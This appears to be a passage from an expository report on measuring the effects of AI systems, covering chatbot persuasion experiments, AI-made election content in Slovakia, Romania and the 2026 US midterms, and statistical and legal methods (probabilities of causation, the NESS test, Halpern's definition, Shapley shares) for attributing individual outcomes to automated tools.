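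When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave, but the charity had kept the first donations. A fundraiser can ask for money while the effect is at its peak, whereas a campaign usually has to wait for election day unless the voter already has a postal ballot.

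*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

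The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15, the true correlation could be between roughly −0.5 and +0.5, so this is weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. It is more telling that opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

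An AI can therefore change what people do without changing what they think. In an election, it might persuade a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote. The formula above leaves out such votes, each of which changes the margin by one instead of two. The American chatbots in the *Nature* study also tried to raise turnout among their own candidate's supporters and lower it among the opponent's, but Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters.

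Signing a petition and giving away part of an unexpected pound are both easy, and the participants did them minutes after a conversation that the researchers had paid them to have. Neither percentage can be applied to voting.

### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find people willing to have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent the bot at least two messages.

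If the 100,000 voters (10%) reached in the election above had only seen such an advertisement, about 885 of them would have talked to the chatbot. At the same rates of switching and persistence, the chatbot would have switched 18 votes and changed the margin by about 35, instead of 4,000.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign between $48 and $74 for each person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. In their experiments, both methods raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about five a month later. However, for the cost estimate they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while the videos would have only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest guess in a survey of 12 experts. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of the videos to about $7 per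 person persuaded, making them much cheaper than the chatbot. The low response to the Meta advertisement is a better reason for the researchers' conclusion that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning.

That conclusion dates from May 2025 and applies to campaigns that have to recruit their audience. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that made its own chatbot favour a candidate could reach them without buying advertisements.

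### Changing the assumptions

The table returns to the election with one million voters and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Votes switched | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% reached, 4% switch, half last, all act | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| 1% reached | 200 | 0.04 |
| 50% reached | 10,000 | 2 |
| 1% of those reached switch | 500 | 0.1 |
| 10% of those reached switch | 5,000 | 1 |
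| A third of the switches last | 1,333 | 0.27 |
| All the switches last | 4,000 | 0.8 |
| Half of those still meaning to switch do so | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The chatbot switches 33 votes if reach, switching and persistence all take their lowest values, and 50,000 if they all take their highest, which changes the margin by 10 points. An experiment that measures only how a conversation changes people's intentions rules out almost none of that range.

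The opponent may have a chatbot too. If each campaign reaches a different tenth of the voters and both are equally persuasive, 2,000 votes switch in each direction. The margin stays the same even though AI has changed 4,000 votes. Gains and losses cancelled out in the same way among the ten loan applicants.

Whether a chatbot changes the winner depends on how close the election is. The official margin already includes the chatbot's effect, so a chatbot that added 4,000 votes to its candidate's margin decided the election only if she won by less than that. If she won by 3,000 votes, she would have lost by 1,000 without it. If she won by 50,000, the chatbot had the same effect on her margin, but she would have won without it.

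### Slovakia in 2023 and Romania in 2024

Shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake. Exit polls put his party narrowly ahead, but it came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's party Smer with about 23%. Many commentators have cited the election as one that a deepfake may have swung.

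For the recording to have cost Progressive Slovakia first place, it would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from that party to Smer. That is roughly one in eight of the supporters Progressive Slovakia would have had without the recording, when its share would have been about 20.5%. If only a tenth of those supporters heard the recording, persuading every listener would not have been enough. If half heard it, about a quarter of those listeners would have had to switch to Smer. That is a lot to expect of one recording, although a smaller effect could still have cost the party seats.

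The error in the exit polls is not evidence that the recording influenced voters. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, so anyone who changed their mind because of the recording had already done so by then, and a late change of mind cannot explain the error.

Romania's result was a much bigger surprise. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had placed well behind the leaders, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The constitutional court annulled the election and noted the use of AI in a campaign of electoral interference, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI tilt the outcome of elections?* The same article reports that AI played some part in four out of five elections worldwide in 2024 but leaves open whether any of this AI use made a difference.

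How large an effect the campaign needed depends on which outcome it is supposed to have changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the campaign must have won him more than 200,000 votes if it was the reason he reached the run-off. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so a campaign far too weak to explain Georgescu's success could still have changed who would face him.

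Polls can also miss a candidate's rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The candidate's supporters may be less willing to answer pollsters, or many voters may decide in the last few days. A surprising result is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't show what the cause was.

Even if the interference changed the result, AI may have contributed little to it. Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 cases of political content made with AI in 2024. They judged 39 deceptive and estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. Slovakia's forgers, for example, could perhaps have hired a voice actor. The estimate covers single items, though, so it is less informative about campaigns that use AI to run thousands of accounts at once.

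### The American midterms of 2026

AI was much more prominent in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 advertisements made with AI, mostly sponsored by Republicans, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Spending on such advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. One showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. He won anyway, and the Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted.

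The polls could have been accurate even if the advertisements had an effect. Pollsters interviewed people who might already have seen the advertisements, so the forecasts could include their effect. Suppose advertisements against a candidate reduce his lead from six points to four. If the last polls then show him four points ahead and he wins by four, the forecast is exactly right, even though he would have won by six without the advertisements.

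Polls are also too imprecise to reveal an effect of this size. In a poll of 1,000 people, the sampling error on one candidate's lead over another is about six points in either direction, or 15 times the 0.4-point change in the example with one million voters.

The advertisements may even have helped the Democrats. Many showed scenes too absurd to believe, and CNA cites a New York Times report that voters may have found them manipulative. The landslide could have happened whether the advertisements lost the Democrats some votes, gained them some or made no difference.

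At $50 per thousand views, the price campaign professionals gave Chen and colleagues for online video in 2024, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views, so reach was probably not the obstacle. The effect per viewer is more doubtful, because ordinary political advertising achieves little. Without AI, the campaigns would presumably have spent much of the money on conventional advertisements, so using AI could have had almost no effect even if the advertisements changed votes.

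The evidence is better for the foreign influence campaigns, because researchers could observe whom they reached. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles. A Russian operation published more than 150,000 posts on X, but even that many posts can hardly switch votes if few voters see them. Low reach is a stronger reason than the Democrats' victory to doubt that the known campaigns mattered. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, cautioned that other campaigns may not have come to light.

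Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions. That is a different outcome from a changed vote, and election results cannot measure it.

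## Can the effect be established in a single case?

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed some people's votes without showing whose. The same problem arises for a defendant who had to pay bail or an applicant who was denied a loan. Each wants to know whether the system changed the outcome in their own case, but an experiment measures the average effect across many cases.

Suppose Nora, who normally used the chronological feed, took part in the X experiment. She was randomly assigned to the algorithmic feed, and seven weeks later she said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable. So did 25.2% of the people who made the same switch, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A larger experiment would measure both percentages more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal what Nora would have said if she had stayed, because she used only one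 feed during the experiment.

### Two probabilities of causation

The most anyone can usually give Nora is a probability. Judea Pearl defined several kinds in 1999, and two of them matter here:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome which followed exposure would not have occurred without it. In symbols, it is P(Y(0) = 0 | exposed, Y = 1). For Nora, it is the chance that she would not have held her view on the chronological feed.
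- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0), the share of all people who would have the outcome with the system and not without it. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) puts it, this is the chance that a randomly selected person is a "responder".

Both depend on Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, so no experiment can measure them directly. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can narrow their possible values.

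Let p1 be the share of people with the outcome under exposure, and p0 the share without exposure. Let a be the share who would have the outcome only under exposure. Three facts limit a:

1. Everyone in this group has the outcome under exposure, so a can't be larger than p1.
2. Nobody in this group has it without exposure, so a can't be larger than 1 − p0.
3. The other people who have the outcome under exposure, p1 − a, would have it without exposure too. They can't outnumber everyone who would have it without exposure, so p1 − a is at most p0, and a is at least p1 − p0.

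Therefore:

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ a ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Because the draw made the groups comparable, the probability of necessity is a as a fraction of everyone who has the outcome under exposure, or a / p1. Dividing by p1 gives:

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

The table applies this to 1,000 people like Nora. It treats assignment to the algorithmic feed as exposure, although some participants did not stay on their assigned feed.

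| Kind of person | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the view on either feed | 196 | 0 |
| Holds it only on the algorithmic feed | 56 | 252 |
| Holds it only on the chronological feed | 0 | 196 |
| Holds it on neither feed | 748 | 552 |

Both columns produce the published percentages, so the algorithm could have led anywhere from 5.6% to 25.2% of people to hold the view. The probability that it was necessary for Nora's answer is between 22% (56 / 252) and 100%. Tian and Pearl proved that every value in such a range fits the data, so adding participants would not narrow Nora's range.

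Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Gauthier and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the difference, so if the 25.2% is right, the lower limit for Nora could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

### If nobody moves the other way

The range shrinks to a single number if the algorithm never led anyone to drop the view. All 196 people who would hold it on the chronological feed would then also hold it on the algorithmic one, so exactly 56 of the 252 would owe it to the algorithm. Nora's probability would be 22%:

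probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − p0/p1

Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Without it, the probability could be higher but not lower. If the algorithm caused 40 people to drop the view, it must have caused 96 to adopt it to produce the same totals, and Nora's probability would be 96 / 252, or 38%.

Monotonicity is plausible for some poisons, which make nobody healthier. It is doubtful for X's algorithm, which showed people more posts by both conservative and liberal activists. Liberal activists wrote 12.9% of the posts in the chronological feed and 16.1% of those in the algorithmic feed, so some users may have become less sympathetic to Trump. Monotonicity is plainly false for a credit model that approves some applicants an officer would refuse and refuses others he would approve, as happened to Dan and Eva.

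### Narrowing the range

Researchers have looked for extra data or milder assumptions that would narrow the range. One approach is to calculate it separately for different kinds of people. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example whose numbers fit a bank. Suppose its applicants are half salaried and half self-employed:

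| Applicants | Loans with the model | Loans with an officer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 salaried | 40 | 10 |
| 100 self-employed | 10 | 80 |
| All 200 | 50 | 90 |

The model reduces lending overall, so the totals alone give a lower limit of zero for the probability that a successful applicant owes her loan to the model. But among salaried applicants, the model must have led to at least 30 loans that the officer would have refused. At least 30 of the 50 successful applicants therefore owe their loans to it, which raises the lower limit to 60%.

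The method has helped less with real data. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a trial in which 236 surgical patients gargled with either liquorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat. Using four of the patients' characteristics, such as body mass index, narrowed the ranges by only 3.8% to 9.0%. For sore throats an hour and a half after patients reached the recovery unit, the estimated lower limit rose from 71% to 73%, and the upper limit stayed at 100%. Characteristics raise the lower limit only when they separate groups that the exposure affects in opposite directions. They reduce the upper limit only when they identify a group in which the outcome is so common that some members must have it with or without the exposure. Sore throats were too rare for that in this trial.

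Another way to lower the upper limit is to assume that a person's two potential outcomes are related. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) shows that even a weak assumption of this kind can narrow the range substantially for outcomes measured on a scale. Such an assumption also works for Nora's yes-or-no answer. People who hold the view on the algorithmic feed are probably at least as likely as anyone else to hold it on the chronological feed, since their politics affect both answers. If so, at least 19.6% of them would have held it anyway, and Nora's probability is at most about 80%. This assumption is much easier to believe than monotonicity, though no experiment can confirm it.

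Information about the steps between the system and the outcome can also narrow the range for the probability of necessity. Suppose a court's risk score can affect a ruling only if the judge opens it, and she opens it in 10% of cases. If 30% of defendants have to pay bail when the score is available and 25% when it is not, the basic formula gives a probability of necessity between 17% and 100%. But the score can have led to bail in at most 10% of cases, so the upper limit falls to 33% (10 / 30).

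Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, use both personal characteristics and intermediate steps to narrow the ranges for outcomes with more than two values, such as no loan, a small loan or a large one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does something similar for analysts who know only part of how the variables affect each other. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that an existing set of formulas for outcomes with more than two values is already sharp, meaning that the ranges cannot be narrowed further without more information or stronger assumptions.

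### People who chose the system themselves

Nora's range applies to people who were assigned the algorithmic feed by lottery. Someone who chose the feed herself might differ from them, and an experiment alone leaves her probability anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Combining the experiment with ordinary records can help, sometimes a great deal. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. The trial alone puts the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused a death at 12.5%, and that limit applies to trial patients, not to people who, like Mr. A, chose the drug. Ordinary records show that half of all patients choose the drug, and that two of every 1,000 who choose it die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoid it. The trial implies that 28 of every 2,000 patients would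 die if none took the drug, and the 1,000 who avoid it already account for all 28. On these figures, Mr. A would have survived without the drug.

In a group of 2,000 patients, half choose the drug. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took it. According to the records, 28 patients who avoided the drug died, which accounts for all of those deaths. The two users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so the probability that it was necessary for Mr. A's death is 100%.

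Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and real data would rarely settle a case so clearly. Still, the method suits companies that run experiments on some users and keep records on the rest. The experiment and the records have to describe the same population, but participants in an online experiment often differ from other users.

### More likely than not

Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, or more than 50% probable. If there are no confounders, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − p0/p1, so it exceeds 50% whenever exposure more than doubles the risk. American courts have often used this doubling of risk as a test. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling, *Cook v. United States*, that applied it to people who developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination. In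 2004, according to Zhang and colleagues, a federal court in California required a doubled risk as proof in litigation over breast implants.

For Nora, the ratio is 25.2 / 19.6, or about 1.3. The ratio was similar for defendants in the Dane County trial who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence. About 55% got cash bail when the score was available, compared with 42% when it was not. Neither experiment can prove that the system was more likely than not to have changed a particular person's outcome. If courts required a doubled risk and accepted no other evidence, X would win every case like Nora's, even though its algorithm changed the answers of at least 56 people in every 1,000.

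But a ratio below two doesn't prove that the system probably made no difference, because 1 − p0/p1 is only a lower limit. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, argues that when the ratio is below two, epidemiological studies alone cannot settle whether causation is more likely than not, and courts must weigh them with the other evidence. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complains that experts treat the lower limit as the probability itself so often that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

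### When exposure brings an outcome forward

The same formula can understate causation even if exposure never prevents an outcome. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with 18 who would have done so without the radiation. The excess is six cases out of 24, or 25%. At least two different processes could have produced these numbers:

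- The radiation caused mutations in six people, who would otherwise have stayed healthy for the whole 20 years. It had no effect on the other 18, so it harmed 25% of those who fell ill.
- The radiation made everyone's leukaemia start five years early. Six people fell ill within the 20 years instead of just after them, and the other 18 also fell ill five years sooner than they would have. It harmed all 24.

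Even a perfect comparison group could not distinguish these two possibilities, because both predict 24 cases with radiation and 18 without. If the law compensates people only when the probability of causation is above 50%, a court relying on the 25% figure would pay nobody, even if the radiation had harmed every claimant. Greenland and Robins therefore warn that estimating this probability from the excess cases is biased against plaintiffs.

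Suppose an AI fraud-detection system delays every housing benefit payment, and 24 families lose their homes within a year, compared with 18 without it. If the delays brought every eviction forward by two months, the system harmed all 24 families, although 18 of them would have been evicted by the end of the year anyway.

This dispute is partly about which outcome the claim concerns. The probability of necessity is 25% here for "evicted within a year" and 100% for "evicted by the date it happened". The choice matters in court because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring lost time directly when timing matters. With a good comparison group, researchers can estimate the average loss, in healthy years or months of housing, even when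 nobody can tell how many people the exposure harmed.

Paying people in proportion to the probability avoids the 50% threshold. Under a proposal that Greenland and Robins discuss, each of the 24 people with leukaemia would get a quarter of full compensation. But if the radiation harmed all of them, a quarter would still be too little.

### Logs, drafts and the order of events

All these figures depend on treating the person as a random member of a group. An investigator who knows more about the case can compare her with a smaller group of people more like her, or rule out influence.

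The order of events is often the most useful evidence. If Nora had posted in June 2023 that the investigations were unacceptable, the experiment that began in July could not have given her that opinion. It could still have kept her from changing her mind, so the post would make it much less likely, though not impossible, that her September answer depended on the algorithm.

Access logs can rule out some of the ways an AI system might have affected a decision. If a log reliably shows that an official never opened a score, and nobody told him what it was, the score itself did not affect his decision. The software might still have influenced the decision by putting the file at the top of his pile.

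Drafts can show what an official intended before he saw the machine's output. Suppose officials at a housing office draft a decision on every application, and the office then shows them a score for a random half. Of the draft refusals, 20% become approvals when there is a score and 4% do when there isn't. For an applicant whose draft refusal became an approval after the official saw her score, the probability that showing it was necessary is at least 80%:

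(20% − 4%) / 20% = 80%

Comparing final approvals would give a much lower figure if most of them had been approvals from the start. Even with a draft, the investigator needs the 4%, because officials sometimes change their minds without input from an AI system.

Asking the official is easier but less reliable. He may want to appear independent or to shift the blame. He may also be mistaken, like the programmers who believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

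### Rerunning the machine

One advantage of investigating software rather than a person is that an investigator can run it again. If a company has saved the exact version of a model, its settings and all its input, the investigator can change one thing and see how the output changes.

Running the same case through the comparison system can settle whether the AI changed the outcome when no person intervenes between the system's output and the outcome. Suppose a bank's model automatically refuses Omar a loan, and the comparison condition is the previous version of the model. Running his file through the previous version shows whether he would have got the loan, so the bank can see both potential outcomes. This holds only if the bank would have given the previous version the same information and acted on its output in the same way.

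A language model may give different answers to the same input, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose a model rejected a grant application. Over many reruns, it rejects the unchanged application 90% of the time and rejects it 20% of the time when the investigator changes only the applicant's age. The formula for Nora applies here too. The probability that the applicant's actual age was necessary for the original rejection is between 78% (0.7 / 0.9) and 89% (0.8 / 0.9). This range is narrow because changing the age makes such a large difference.

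Rerunning an AI system can show what it would have displayed or recommended, but not how a person would have responded. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to compare both versions of the same person's feed at the same moment, but they could observe that person's opinions after only one of them.

Evidence about how people respond has to come from another source. Suppose Omar's bank uses the model only to advise its officers, and a rerun shows that the model would have recommended approval if he had lived in a different postcode. To measure how much the recommendations affect decisions, the bank gives officers realistic test files, each with a randomly chosen recommendation. The officers refuse 70% of the files marked "refuse" and 20% of those marked "approve". When an officer refuses a file marked "refuse", the probability that the recommendation was necessary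 for the refusal is therefore at least 71% ((0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7).

If Omar's file resembles the test files and his officer behaved like the officers in the test, his postcode more likely than not caused the bank to refuse him the loan. A lawyer for the bank could challenge both assumptions. She might show, for example, that this officer had refused similar applicants whom the model recommended, which would suggest that he would have refused Omar even if the model had recommended him.

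## What if something else would have produced the same outcome?

Suppose the bank's lawyer is right that Omar's officer would have refused him whatever the model recommended. The recommendation then fails the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Measuring an effect as Y(1) − Y(0) applies the same test to a single case. The test usually works well, but it gives odd results when a second cause would have produced the same outcome.

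### One applicant and two screening tools

Petra applies to rent a flat. Her landlord has a credit tool, which checks whether applicants pay their debts, and an eviction tool, which searches court records for past evictions. A rejection by either tool is enough for a refusal, and Petra would fail both checks. The landlord could set the tools up in two ways:

- In parallel, both tools check every file, and both reject Petra. This is overdetermination, a case in which two or more causes were present and each would have produced the outcome alone.
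- In sequence, the credit tool goes first, and the eviction tool sees only the files that pass. The credit tool rejects Petra, so the eviction tool never opens her file. This is pre-emption, a case in which one cause produced the outcome and a backup would have done so had it failed.

In both set-ups, Petra would still have been without a flat if the landlord had removed only one of the tools. So neither tool passes the but-for test, and the probability of necessity is zero for each. But if the landlord had removed both, she would have got the flat.

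When the tools run in sequence, the test also misses an obvious difference between them, since the credit tool rejected Petra and the eviction tool did nothing. Her potential outcomes can't reveal this difference, because they are the same in both set-ups:

| Tools in use | Petra's result |
|---|---|
| Both | Refused |
| Credit tool only | Refused |
| Eviction tool only | Refused |
| Neither | Gets the flat |

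A landlord who switched the tools on and off at random for many applicants like Petra would get this table under either set-up. To tell the set-ups apart, an investigator has to find out how the software handled her file.

### "Someone else would have done the same"

The credit tool's supplier might tell Petra that its product made no difference, because the eviction tool would have rejected her anyway. This is true compared with using the eviction tool alone, but false compared with no screening at all. The eviction tool's supplier could truthfully say the same about its own product, but it doesn't follow that the two tools together made no difference.

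If each supplier accepts responsibility only for refusals that would not have happened without its tool, many refusals can be left out. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a landlord who runs two tools in parallel and refuses anyone either tool rejects. Each tool rejects 200 people, and 150 people are on both lists, so the landlord refuses 250 in total. Removing either tool would spare only the 50 people it alone rejected. The suppliers would therefore accept responsibility for 100 refusals between them, and neither would accept responsibility for the other 150.

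The supplier's reply also makes a factual claim that may be wrong, as it is for 50 of the 200 people the credit tool rejected. Petra can check the claim in her own case if the landlord runs her file through the eviction tool. It is much harder to check a claim that the landlord would otherwise have bought a rival product, or that a letting agent would have reached the same decision.

Outcomes described as "the same" can also differ in timing. If the eviction tool takes a week longer than the credit tool, Petra might use that week to correct a mistake in her court record. She would then have lost the flat because of the credit tool, even though the eviction tool would have rejected her file as it stood on the first day.

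### Lewis on chains of dependence

Lewis dealt with pre-emption through chains of dependence. In his account, one event causes another if a series of events connects them and each depends on the one before it.

To apply this to Petra, we need more detail about the set-up in sequence. When the credit tool rejects a file, the software deletes it from the eviction tool's queue and then puts the applicant's name on the credit tool's refusal list. That night, it refuses everyone on the list and makes an offer to everyone else who is not still in the queue. The chain has two links:

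1. Petra's name is on the credit tool's list because the credit tool rejected her. Otherwise it would not be there.
2. The landlord refuses her because her name is on that list. If a glitch had kept it off, the eviction tool would no longer have had her file, and she would have received an offer.

The second link holds only if we imagine the glitch without changing earlier events. Someone might object that if Petra's name had been missing, the credit tool must have passed her, and the eviction tool would then have rejected her. Lewis called this kind of reasoning, from effects back to causes, "backtracking" and excluded it. The credit tool therefore caused the refusal, while the eviction tool did nothing that could start a chain and so did not cause it.

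When the tools run in parallel, each has its own list, and a name on either list is enough for a refusal. Taking Petra's name off one list would not prevent the refusal, because her name would still be on the other. The refusal does not depend on any step that belongs to only one tool, so neither tool counts as a cause. Lewis set aside symmetrical cases like this because he had no firm intuitions about them.

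His chains also fail in cases that philosophers call late pre-emption. Suppose both tools start at noon and run until the landlord's system sends a refusal. The credit tool rejects Petra at 12:01, and the system refuses her at once. The eviction tool would have rejected her at 12:05, so she would still have been refused if anything had gone wrong after the credit tool's rejection. So no chain links the credit tool to the refusal, although the tool plainly caused it.

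### Wright's test

The law professor Richard Wright proposed a different fix in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, which lawyers call the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

In the parallel set-up, the credit tool's rejection and the landlord's rule that one rejection is enough form a set that is sufficient for a refusal. The rule alone would not produce a refusal, so the credit tool's rejection is a necessary element of that set. The eviction tool also rejected Petra, but this doesn't matter because the set leaves it out. The same reasoning makes the eviction tool's rejection a cause too.

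When the tools run in sequence, the credit tool is a cause for the same reason. The eviction tool is not a cause, because it never rejected her and the set can include only conditions that actually existed.

Wright requires a set of conditions to be causally sufficient, meaning that every step of the process it describes must have taken place. When the tools run in sequence, this rules out the eviction tool as a cause of Petra's refusal, because it never received her file. Without this requirement, the eviction tool might seem to count as a cause. It is installed, it rejects people with Petra's record, and it sees every file the credit tool passes. Together with the landlord's rule, these facts guarantee a refusal whatever the credit tool does, and the eviction tool is necessary to that guarantee. Wright's requirement gives the right answer, but to apply it the investigator must know which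 process produced the refusal, which may be what is in dispute.

### Halpern's modified definition

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern wrote a definition that works on explicit models of a process. He had developed earlier versions with Pearl, and published this one in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Let X be one event or a combination of events. X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

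1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. If X had been different, and some set of other variables had stayed at the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened. The set can be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Let C be 1 if the credit tool rejects Petra and 0 if not, and let E be 1 if the eviction tool rejects her and 0 if not. In both set-ups, the landlord refuses her if C or E is 1.

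When the tools run in parallel, C and E are both 1. Changing C to 0 does not get Petra the flat, whether or not we hold E at its actual value, so the credit tool's rejection alone fails the second condition. The eviction tool's rejection alone fails it for the same reason. Changing both to 0 gets her the flat, and neither change is enough alone, so the two rejections together are the cause. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

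In sequence, E depends on C:

E = 1 − C

Here C is 1, so E is 0. If we change C to 0 and let E change with it, E becomes 1 and the landlord still refuses Petra. But the second condition lets us hold E at its actual value of 0. With C and E both at 0, she gets the flat, so the credit tool's rejection is a cause by itself. The eviction tool's rejection fails the first condition because it never happened.

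| Test | In parallel | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither tool | Neither tool |
| Lewis's chains | Neither tool | Credit tool |
| Wright's test | Each tool | Credit tool |
| Halpern's modified definition | The two rejections together | Credit tool |

All three repairs therefore agree about the set-up in which the tools run in sequence. Wright and Halpern disagree about the other set-up mostly in wording, since both connect each tool to the refusal. Lewis disagrees with them more seriously, because on his account neither tool caused the refusal, even though it would not have happened if both had been absent.

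The verdict under Halpern's definition also depends on what the model includes. If an expert records only whether the eviction tool would reject Petra, and not whether it did, the two set-ups have the same equations and get the same verdict. The definition makes it easier to see where people disagree about causation, but they still have to agree on the model.

### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

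Some researchers want to know how much each cause contributed. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), based on an earlier version of the definition that counts each parallel rejection as a cause by itself. They set the degree of responsibility at

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. Something that is not a cause gets zero.

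When the tools run in parallel, Petra's refusal would depend on the credit tool if one thing changed and the eviction tool had passed her. Each tool's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2. When the tools run in sequence, the eviction tool has not rejected her, so her refusal already depends on the credit tool without any change. The credit tool's degree of responsibility is then 1, and the eviction tool's is 0.

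These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6, and the 11 degrees add up to almost 2. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1.

The Shapley value always divides up the whole outcome. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players achieves together. It imagines adding the players one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each player the average of what it adds. Let v be 1 if the tools in use are enough to get Petra refused, and 0 if they are not. Then:

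credit tool's share = ½ × [v(credit) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(eviction)]

This is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1), or 1/2. The eviction tool gets the other half.

The calculation uses only the four results in the first table, which are the same in both set-ups. When the tools run in sequence, the Shapley value therefore attributes half of the refusal to a tool that never opened Petra's file. An analyst could avoid this by keeping the eviction tool's behaviour fixed at what it actually did, which would give the credit tool the whole share. But the analyst would then be deciding which tool caused the refusal before calculating the shares.

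The main objection to both measures is that they divide credit or blame but don't show what would have happened otherwise. The credit tool's share in Petra's case is 1/2, but she would have had no chance of getting the flat without it either. For the 250 people the landlord refused, Shapley shares assign each tool 125 refusals, which are the 50 it produced alone and half of the 150 that both produced. If a regulator switched off the credit tool, only 50 more people would get flats, not 125.

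A tool's share can also change when nothing about the applicant has changed. If the eviction tool's supplier split its product into two tools, each of which rejected Petra, the credit tool's share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 on either measure in the parallel set-up. A court might still use shares to divide compensation between suppliers, but it would need a reason to think the division was fair, because the shares aren't estimates of each tool's effect.

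### When the other cause is a person's response

The eviction tool gives Petra the same result whatever the credit tool does, but people react to what a system tells them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment P, the clinician accepts and the patient dies. An investigator might find that the patient would probably have survived if the AI had suggested treatment Q. This could be because Q is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden Q and chosen something else.

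These invented figures show how to separate the two. Of such patients, 40% survive with P, 50% with Q and 80% with the clinician's own choice. The clinician always accepts P but overrides Q half the time.

- If the AI suggests P, 40% survive.
- If it suggests Q, half the patients get Q and half get the clinician's choice, so 65% survive.
- If it suggests P but the clinician responds as she would have responded to Q, half get P and half get her choice, so 60% survive.

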